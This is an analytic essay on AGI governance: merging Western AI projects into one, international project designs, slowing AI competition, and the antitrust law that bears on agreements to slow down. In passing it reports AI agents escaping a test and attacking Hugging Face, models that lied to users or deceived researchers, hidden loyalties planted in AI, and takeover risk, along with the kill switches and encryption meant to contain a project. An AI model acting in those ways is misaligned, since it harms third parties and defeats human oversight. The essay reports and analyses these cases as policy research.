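Some people want governments to create a single project. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the US government merged the country's AGI developers or shut down all but the leading one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, call it a rough research note and use "Western" to mean mostly American.

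Supporters of merging American AI developers into one project expect it to reduce racing, because a company that fears losing to a domestic rival may neglect safety to get ahead. But Hadshar and Davidson think the improvement could be small. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and the government could prevent the worst corner-cutting by regulating separate companies instead. Merging would also end some useful rivalry. Competitors scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and have a reason to make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

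Merging American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling chips should speed up the American project and extend its lead, which would give it more time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But China might merge its own developers in response. For example, if the United States were 24 months from AGI and China were 30 months away, a merger that saved the Americans six months would double their lead to twelve months. If China then merged its developers and saved ten months, the lead would shrink to two. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas might also slow the American project. Hadshar and Davidson point out that leaders who had set up the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

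Katzke and Futerman argue that a long lead could be dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believed that too, they would see an American project as a threat to their country's survival, and might attack its data centres before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if each expected the other to. They are addressing people who already assume that the advantage would be decisive. If AI's military value grew gradually, other countries could keep up, and both racing and a pre-emptive attack would make less sense.

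Merging the leading AI projects into one would concentrate power, though Hadshar and Davidson are unsure by how much. The merged project would have more resources than any single company has now, and no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, because no rival would be selling better ones. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Good design could offset some of this, for instance by letting many companies sell access to the project's models. If one company was going to dominate anyway, merging would increase the concentration of power less.

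In the most extreme case, someone could use the project to seize the state. According to *AI-enabled coups*, another Forethought report, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so someone who controlled part of an automated army might not need the rest to succeed. The project's leaders could also give its AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards a small group's interests. Experts at a rival project might detect these, but a merged project would have no rival to do so. However, Hadshar and Davidson add that fierce competition could make secret loyalties easier to install, because a chief executive could use it as an excuse to skip checks.

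A single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might try to steal from it sooner. So Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether merging projects would make theft less likely. They think merging is more likely to stop small groups from getting AI models than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

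Readers disputed this on the forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. One supposed that a thief had a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project. With three projects, the thief might divide its effort and have only a 33 per cent chance against each, but its chance of robbing at least one would be 70 per cent (1 − 0.67³). An author replied that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and that the US government could probably provide strong security for two to five projects. Another reply was that a merged project might employ 1,000 people where three separate laboratories had employed 300 between them, which would give spies more people to recruit.

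After weighing all four effects, Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether merging would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad, because the concentration of power would outweigh benefits that better regulation could mostly provide anyway. They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the choice between one project and several. Both arrangements need the US government to do its job well, so a government that would regulate several projects badly would probably run one badly too.

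Rising training costs might leave only one project, whatever governments decide. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that cost alone would do this. If training an AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it was worth $250 billion, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. To stop a leader from getting too far ahead, they suggest requiring it to sell rivals the weights (the trained parameters) of models made with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. Effective computation counts better methods as extra computation. If it grew tenfold each year, rivals could buy a model about as good as the leader's best from a year earlier. If it grew tenfold each month, they would be only about a month behind. The rule would therefore shorten the leader's head start automatically during an intelligence explosion, when this would be needed most.

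### The case for a single project

The main argument for one project is that each additional project adds another chance of catastrophe. One critic in the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophes. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of building an AI that turns against people, five projects together carry a 23 per cent risk. This argument extends Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis to AI development and assumes that destruction is easier than defence. Under that assumption, a safe AI built three months before a dangerous one would not protect anyone for long. The critic would prefer a single controlled process that inspects each new system carefully and uses the safe ones to make building the next one safer.

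A single project could also stop more easily. If its researchers saw early signs that an AI was deceiving them, they could investigate before training a stronger one, without worrying that a domestic competitor would carry on. A government that wanted a pause would only have to persuade one organisation. Some commenters on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* count bureaucracy as an advantage, and one thinks the most important effect of merging would be to slow AI down. The author who replied to him agreed that this was a reasonable position but didn't favour delays that also made the project less competent.

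One of the authors replied to the urn argument that one good project might save the rest. A responsible developer could find a reliable way to make AI safe and share it, or produce experimental evidence of danger that convinced everyone else to be careful. If each of five projects independently has a 40 per cent chance of making its AI safe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent, and the chance that all five succeed is 1 per cent. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success is enough, but much worse if a single failure is fatal.

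But the five projects might not be independent. If all five developers relied on the same safety method, they could succeed or fail together, and the chance of success would be about 40 per cent, the same as for one project.

The author expected one good project to outweigh the bad ones for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. His critic doubted that competition was improving safety. Companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers, including the critic, used them anyway because they were more capable. The author agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. In a later comment on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, he wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

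That later view may be the most useful of the exchange because it treats the number of projects as a matter of degree. A second project provides a check on the first and another attempt at safety. A sixth adds less of both but about as much risk as any other project.

### Does the answer depend on the odds of an AI takeover?

Another commenter objected that the analysis seemed to "hinge entirely" on a low estimated chance that AI systems would take control. Which humans hold power matters only if AI systems haven't taken it from them. Hadshar and Davidson say that they put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many people do, and that they haven't modelled how the risks trade off.

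The table uses a simple calculation of the total chance of an AI takeover or a human dictatorship to show how much the estimate matters. It assumes that merging cuts the chance of a takeover by a fifth, but raises the chance of a dictatorship from 5 to 10 per cent if no takeover happens.

| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Either disaster, several projects | Either disaster, one project |
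|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 46.0% |

With these numbers, merging is the better choice for anyone who thinks the chance of a takeover is above about 22 per cent. The critic is therefore right that two people who accept the same account of power could still disagree about merging.

In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the authors reply that a higher estimate would not settle the matter, since merging might not reduce the chance of takeover at all. If merging provoked China into racing harder, it could increase both risks, and then no estimate would make it worthwhile. They also say it isn't obvious whether rule by AI or by a human dictator would be worse, although the table treats the two as equally bad.

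The choice depends on how likely a takeover is and whether merging projects would make it less likely. People who are very worried about takeover have often thought hard about the first question, but the second depends mostly on how Beijing would react.

### Designs between one and several

One proposal would merge only pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a foundation model. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a co-author describes a project that would do little besides pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. The law would bar the project from selling services itself, so it could not charge customers monopoly prices or use its profits for political lobbying. There would be no domestic race to train ever larger models, because only one organisation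 would train them.

This proposal would preserve competition on price and service but give up variety in the underlying models. Every product would start from the same trained model, so a flaw that the project's tests missed could reach all the companies' customers at once. The proposal would also let the project make AI agents for its own research, and faster research could make a lead decisive.

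An alternative to merging the projects is to keep several but require each to get a central body's permission before training a much more capable model. One critic said that regulation this strict amounts to centralisation. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* disagrees, because a regulator that can refuse permission doesn't own the technology. A regulator that wanted to misuse AGI would need a developer's cooperation, while the head of a merged project would already have the system.

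Countries could also build AGI jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed design based on Intelsat, the satellite organisation. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Countries that did not join but agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the equity. The note tentatively calls this the best feasible option, but identifies slow decisions and concentrated power as risks.

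The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values the AI should have or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but could not make one by itself. However, investors could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity, and only countries could vote. If companies bought all of it and the treaty did not count their shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. That is more than two-thirds, so only the need for other founders' agreement would stop it from making major decisions alone.

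In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill defends a coalition of democracies partly by counting the people it would represent. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters is proportionally a far larger step than moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion. This is a good reason to prefer a coalition to a dictator, but the number of people is a poor measure of how much their values differ. A coalition of nine wealthy countries with similar institutions could leave out most of the world's religious and political traditions.

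Another option is wider ownership. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies develop AGI with shareholders from many countries, under stronger corporate governance and a government's rules. This would require fewer new institutions than a treaty, which would help if AGI arrives soon. But shareholders get influence in proportion to how much they invest, so the proposal would spread profits more widely than control.

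### What would keep the limits in force?

Each of these designs relies on limits that the project might later want to escape. Competing companies have to offer good products or lose customers, whereas a single project would offer them only because a rule required it. Hadshar and Davidson note that such rules are easier to reverse. They haven't seen a convincing account of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful.

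Forethought's design for a joint project uses physical limits as well as legal ones. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt its models and give each founder a part, so unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders.

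These measures would be strongest at the beginning. Once hospitals, banks and power grids ran on the project's AI, a prime minister who turned it off would harm her own country first. Encryption protects a stored model well, but the project has to decrypt the model to run it, so the operators might be able to copy it unless the hardware prevented that. Countries that make chip equipment could threaten to withhold it, but that would mainly limit new chips. A project with enough working chips for three years could ignore the threat throughout a six-month intelligence explosion.

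Limits are more likely to hold if breaking them requires the cooperation of many people who don't depend on the project. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that developers share their AI's capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. A court or parliament with advanced AI of its own could better check what the project's experts told it.

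The joint project's members would also have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat did replace its interim terms with permanent ones, but competition also drove its later changes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it began to compete with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and was privatised in 2001 under that pressure. An AGI project that banned frontier training elsewhere would have removed this kind of competition. Its members might still renegotiate on time, but the country with 52 per cent of the votes would have little reason to give any up.

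Some of these limits would need laws that don't exist yet. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which had no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Officials without legal powers could advise a merged project but would struggle to stop it.

### Which options could people recover?

Governments can merge several projects later more easily than they can split one up. The separate companies would still have their staff, chips and methods, and a government could order them to combine. A merged project might resist being divided, and would have grown more powerful in the meantime. Delaying a merger therefore has more option value than merging now. The table shows what each arrangement gives up and what it would take to get it back.

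| Arrangement | What people give up | What recovery would need |
|---|---|---|
| Several projects | The ability to pause all development by stopping one organisation | A merger or strict licensing, before one project gets decisively ahead |
| One national project | Rival experts, independent research and competing services | A government that is willing and still able to break it up |
| One project for pre-training, many sellers | Variety in the underlying models | Chips and training staff for at least one new developer |
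| A joint international project | Frontier research outside the project, and any member's freedom to act alone | Agreement to renegotiate while members can still shut it down |

Delaying a merger can also do irreversible harm. Nobody can recall a model after a thief has copied it, and a catastrophe caused by one careless project would remove far more options than a merger. Waiting could also lead to a worse merger. In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill expects that if a private company were about to build AGI, a government would step in and set up its own project in haste and without other countries. Keeping the option of a merger therefore means designing it and writing its limits into law in advance.

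Abandoned research approaches could be especially slow to recover. One commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* said that supporters of a single nuclear fusion reactor design, the tokamak, had won most of the government funding for about half a century. He suspected that better designs exist and that nobody found them because the money went elsewhere. Another replied that fusion was too hard until magnets, materials and electronics improved, so centralisation was more likely a result of slow progress than its cause. A third estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs, many of which date from the 1960s. If so, people can revive an abandoned approach from old papers, but they may take decades to try.

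A government can prepare for both one leading project and several without choosing between them now. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a strategy from RAND, an American policy research organisation. The strategy advises the United States to spend money on preserving its options because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. It includes technology for verifying agreements, better information about who has large amounts of computing power, and emergency plans. Katzke and Futerman also want verification, so that each country could see that the other was not secretly racing. The same tools would help a regulator watch several companies or a group of countries watch one project.

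## Should AI competition be slowed to preserve diversity?

Slowing AI competition would give people more time to try alternatives before one of them wins. It could also keep competitors in their current positions, with the leaders retaining their customers. The outcome depends on who slows down and what they stop doing.

### Four kinds of slowdown

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of ability. Several different policies fit that definition. The leading developers could pause while others continue, or all developers could pause. A government could cap the computation used in any one training run. It could also require a costly licence or audit, which slows developers even if that isn't the purpose.

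Suppose the followers are four months behind the leaders and both advance at the same pace. If only the leaders pause for four months, the followers catch up. If everyone pauses for four months, the followers are still four months behind when work resumes, and the leaders have been selling the better product during the pause.

This assumes that the followers would progress just as fast without the leaders, but they learn a good deal from them. They read the leaders' papers and train on the leaders' models' answers, a technique known as distillation. Suppose the followers make 0.6 months of progress each month by their own efforts, and copying closes another tenth of the gap. When the gap is four months, they advance by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 month per month, which just keeps up with the leaders. Once the leaders stop, copying yields less and less:

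next month's gap = 0.9 × this month's gap − 0.6.

After four months the followers are still 0.6 months behind and need part of a fifth month to catch up. If the leaders resume after four months, the gap grows back to three months within a year. If the followers made no progress of their own and closed a quarter of the gap each month by copying, they would be 1.3 months behind at the end of the pause and could never overtake the leaders. Copying also makes the followers' models more like the leaders', so buyers get more suppliers but not more independent approaches.

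Pausing releases has a different effect from pausing research. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If the leaders in the first copying example kept working for four months but released nothing, the followers would come within 0.6 months of the newest public model but would be 4.6 months behind the unreleased ones. A ranking of the public models would show the gap closing even though it was growing.

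A cap on training scale constrains only the developers who would otherwise exceed it. By Epoch AI's estimates, a cap of 10²⁶ calculations would have stopped xAI from training Grok 4 but not OpenAI from training GPT-5. A cap would also limit how much a newcomer has to spend to match the largest training runs. If a run at the cap costs $200 million, a newcomer with that much could match the largest run of a rival with $2 billion, but the rival could still spend the difference on staff, data and experiments. A cap would also favour methods that work well at a small scale over those that need a lot of computation, as neural networks did before they beat the alternatives.

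Licences, audits and waits for approval are hardest on small developers. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing to sell yet would spend $30 million during a three-month review, while an established company could keep selling its previous model. Legislators can reduce this burden by exempting small developers. For example, the draft Great American AI Act required twice-yearly audits only of the largest developers, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

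| Policy | Leaders' advantage | Independent approaches | Cost of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders pause alone | Shrinks, then partly returns | Few added if followers catch up by copying | Little changed |
| Everyone pauses | Stays the same | Little changed, unless small experiments continue | Higher for newcomers with no income |
| Cap on training scale | Shrinks where scale matters most | More cheap methods, fewer that need scale | Lower |
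| Costly licence or audit | Grows | Fewer, if small developers give up | Higher |

### What slowing could buy

Slowing is most useful when people need time to test an alternative and would find it hard to switch later. In the earlier example of option value, technology A was worth 10 for certain, B had a 0.3 chance of being worth 20, and waiting for a test of B yielded 13. Spread those values evenly over ten years, and let a test of B take one year. If everyone waits for the result, they lose a tenth of the benefits and get 13 × 0.9 = 11.7. If everyone uses A during the test and then switches to B if it is good, at a cost of s, they get

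1 + 0.3 × (18 − s) + 0.7 × 9.

This figure is 12.4 if the switching cost is 1 and 10.3 if it is 8, so waiting is the better policy only when the switching cost is high. Because the argument is about adoption, it supports delay for a court or hospital about to build its records around one AI system, but it doesn't directly support slowing the research that produces new systems.

Slower research could also help by making it less risky to work on something unusual. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose at a rate of about 16 points a year between August 2025 and April 2026. Suppose a new design takes a year to develop and ends up 10 points above the top score at the start of that year. At that rate it would arrive 6 points behind the leading model, and investors would probably call it a failure. If the top score rose half as fast, the same design would arrive 2 points ahead.

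But the benefit disappears if the slowdown also delays the new design. If the design took two years to develop, the frontier would have moved 16 points and the design would again arrive 6 points behind. A slowdown meant to preserve variety would therefore have to exempt the small experiments in which new designs begin, which a cap on scale does better than a general pause.

Governments could also use a slowdown to learn which rules work. If researchers need 18 months to test an audit rule, then at the recent rate the leading model will have changed about 11 times by the end, and the findings may concern systems that nobody uses anymore. Somebody would still have to compare the rules and pay for the alternative designs, because a pause in which nobody did either would only postpone convergence.

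### What slowing could cost

A general slowdown protects whoever is ahead when it starts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents this as a merit in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. Protecting that advantage is a sensible way to get companies to take part, but it is a poor way to help their challengers, and some of them have said so. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposal the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation.

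Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a future treatment would save 100,000 people a year, getting it six months late would mean 50,000 more deaths. Nobody knows how many such treatments depend on faster progress at the frontier, and doctors and scientists could still use existing models during a slowdown.

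Developers who don't slow down would gain on those who do. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so if their progress were independent, they would catch up seven months into an American pause. If they instead closed a tenth of the gap each month by copying, and the rest of their current progress came from their own work, they would need more than eleven months. Neither figure is a forecast, but the difference shows how much the speed at which a pausing country would lose its lead depends on where followers' progress comes from.

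A Chinese lead wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of independent approaches, but Amodei worries about it for other reasons, and his plan includes measures to prevent it. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would slow the followers while the leaders slowed themselves, so the plan as a whole might not narrow the gap between them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

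### The calls and pauses of 2026

The main calls to slow AI in 2026 were about safety, not diversity. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, writing that society "may need the option to buy time" to address risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

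The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories wanted the ability to arrange a pause, because no company or country can slow the field alone. They did not ask for the pause itself. This is an argument from option value, but the option they wanted to keep was slowing down, not a diversity of AI designs. A reliable way to slow down would have satisfied them even if only one design existed.

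Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He argued for acting then because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout under his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too.

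In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors.

Amodei proposes the speed limits for safety, but they could matter more for diversity than anything else in the plan because they would act on the process most likely to produce a single winner. In the earlier example, a leader with better research tools stretched a four-month lead to 7.2 months within a year. If a speed limit cut its monthly gain from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent it lost each month to copying, the lead would shrink to 2.8 months. Such a limit would require someone to watch how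 companies use AI internally, which is much harder than inspecting a product. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb such research.

Some AI companies had already slowed their work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and slowed other work, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

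The US government also slowed the leading AI companies. In June it imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

President Trump rejected a general slowdown. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that it calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These safety measures govern how a company works, so they don't directly help its competitors. A small developer can ignore the accord, but it may lose business if large customers start to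 expect an auditor.

It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from the pauses or the export controls. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, so even followers who kept up their full pace could have closed only about an eighth of the four-month gap. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary by several months, which is too much to detect a two-week change. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September and ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index that month, behind Anthropic, which had also paused some of its training. The export controls probably sent some of Anthropic's customers elsewhere for a few weeks, but they restricted the use of finished models, so the company could still train new ones. To measure the effect, researchers would need data on customers' spending and the dates when models finished training, most of which the companies keep private.

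### Why an agreement to slow may be illegal

Any company may slow its own work, but it risks losing customers to rivals that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no laboratory thinks it can risk slowing down alone. An agreement to slow down together would stop rivals from taking advantage of each other's restraint. A price-fixing cartel works the same way, which is why the proposal raises antitrust problems.

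Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal without looking at their effects, including "naked" restrictions on output, whose only purpose is to limit what competitors produce. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks the legality of a pacing agreement would depend on which test a court applied. A court would be more suspicious of a promise to slow down together than of a joint investment in safety research that let each company set its own timetable.

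A good motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge thinks the AI companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions necessary to such cooperation.

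Technical cooperation can reduce variety. In Europe, carmakers worked together on equipment to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies that agreed on a safety standard could likewise stop competing to exceed it. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* also points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when an outside competitor's model may go on sale.

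### Guidance and exemptions

US companies have had little official guidance on which collaborations between competitors antitrust law allows. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May. In July they were still working on the replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

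The old guidelines treated independent research as worth protecting. The agencies would not normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent efforts could do comparable work. A pacing agreement would have to include every frontier developer to be effective, so it would fail that test. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has recommended a threshold of 25 per cent of the market for research collaborations, according to AI Central. The largest developers together would probably exceed that threshold.

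Existing law gives clearer support for sharing warnings. A 2014 statement by the two agencies said companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats, as long as they did not share prices, costs or plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that a similar approach could cover weaknesses in AI models and reports of misuse, but would not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. A favourable answer would indicate how the department intends to act, but customers and states could still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits the legal risks of joint research, offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

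Proposals for an exemption vary considerably in breadth. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun debating that bill by early November, and Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers still negotiating additions at the end of the month.

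Amodei asked for a waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI said it didn't need a waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google. But according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Enforcers from both parties have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers that protect them from challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. *How to Govern the Pacing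 of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse".

In a survey published in November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who replied opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That is a good reason when nobody yet knows which kinds of cooperation will be useful.

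Congress could also avoid the problem by imposing limits itself. Companies that obey a law don't need to agree with each other, and legislators could consult the small developers and customers who would be left out of a private negotiation. Large companies might still influence the rules, but they would have to do so partly in public. Amodei's November outline relies on legislation, although his first essay notes that some coordination between companies would need government support.

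### Slowing compared with narrower measures

Most of what slowing could do for diversity, other policies could do at a lower cost. The table compares them.

| Measure | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| General slowdown | Time to compare designs and rules, and the leaders' position | Later benefits, and an advantage for those who don't take part |
| Speed limit on AI-run research | Followers' chance of keeping up | Slower discovery, and close inspection of private research |
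| Sharing warnings about dangers | Each company's freedom to set its own pace | Some risk that talks spread to prices or release dates |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies' freedom to choose their own designs | Staff and security costs, which weigh most on small developers |
| Grants and computing for neglected designs | Independent approaches | Public money, much of it spent on ideas that fail |
| Easier switching and merger control | Customers' ability to leave, and independent rivals | Regulators' mistakes, and less money for start-ups that hope to sell |

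Slowing AI is expensive because it delays the benefits for everyone. If AI gives its users $100 billion of benefits a year, a three-month delay loses about $25 billion, enough to fund 250 research projects at $100 million each. The benefits of avoiding a delay can't simply be spent on grants, but the comparison suggests that slowing is the cheaper way to get the same variety only if the grants needed would cost more than about $25 billion. Grants also fund alternative designs directly, while a slowdown helps them only if somebody uses the time to work on them.

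The case for slowing is stronger if AI-run research lets one developer get far ahead of the others. Grants that keep other designs within a few months of the frontier would not help much if the frontier then moved several years ahead, and customers could switch easily only if a comparable product existed. A speed limit might then be the only measure in the table that preserved competition. Regulators would have to impose it early. If they waited until the four-month lead in the earlier example had grown to 7.2 months, holding every developer to the same pace would preserve the larger lead.
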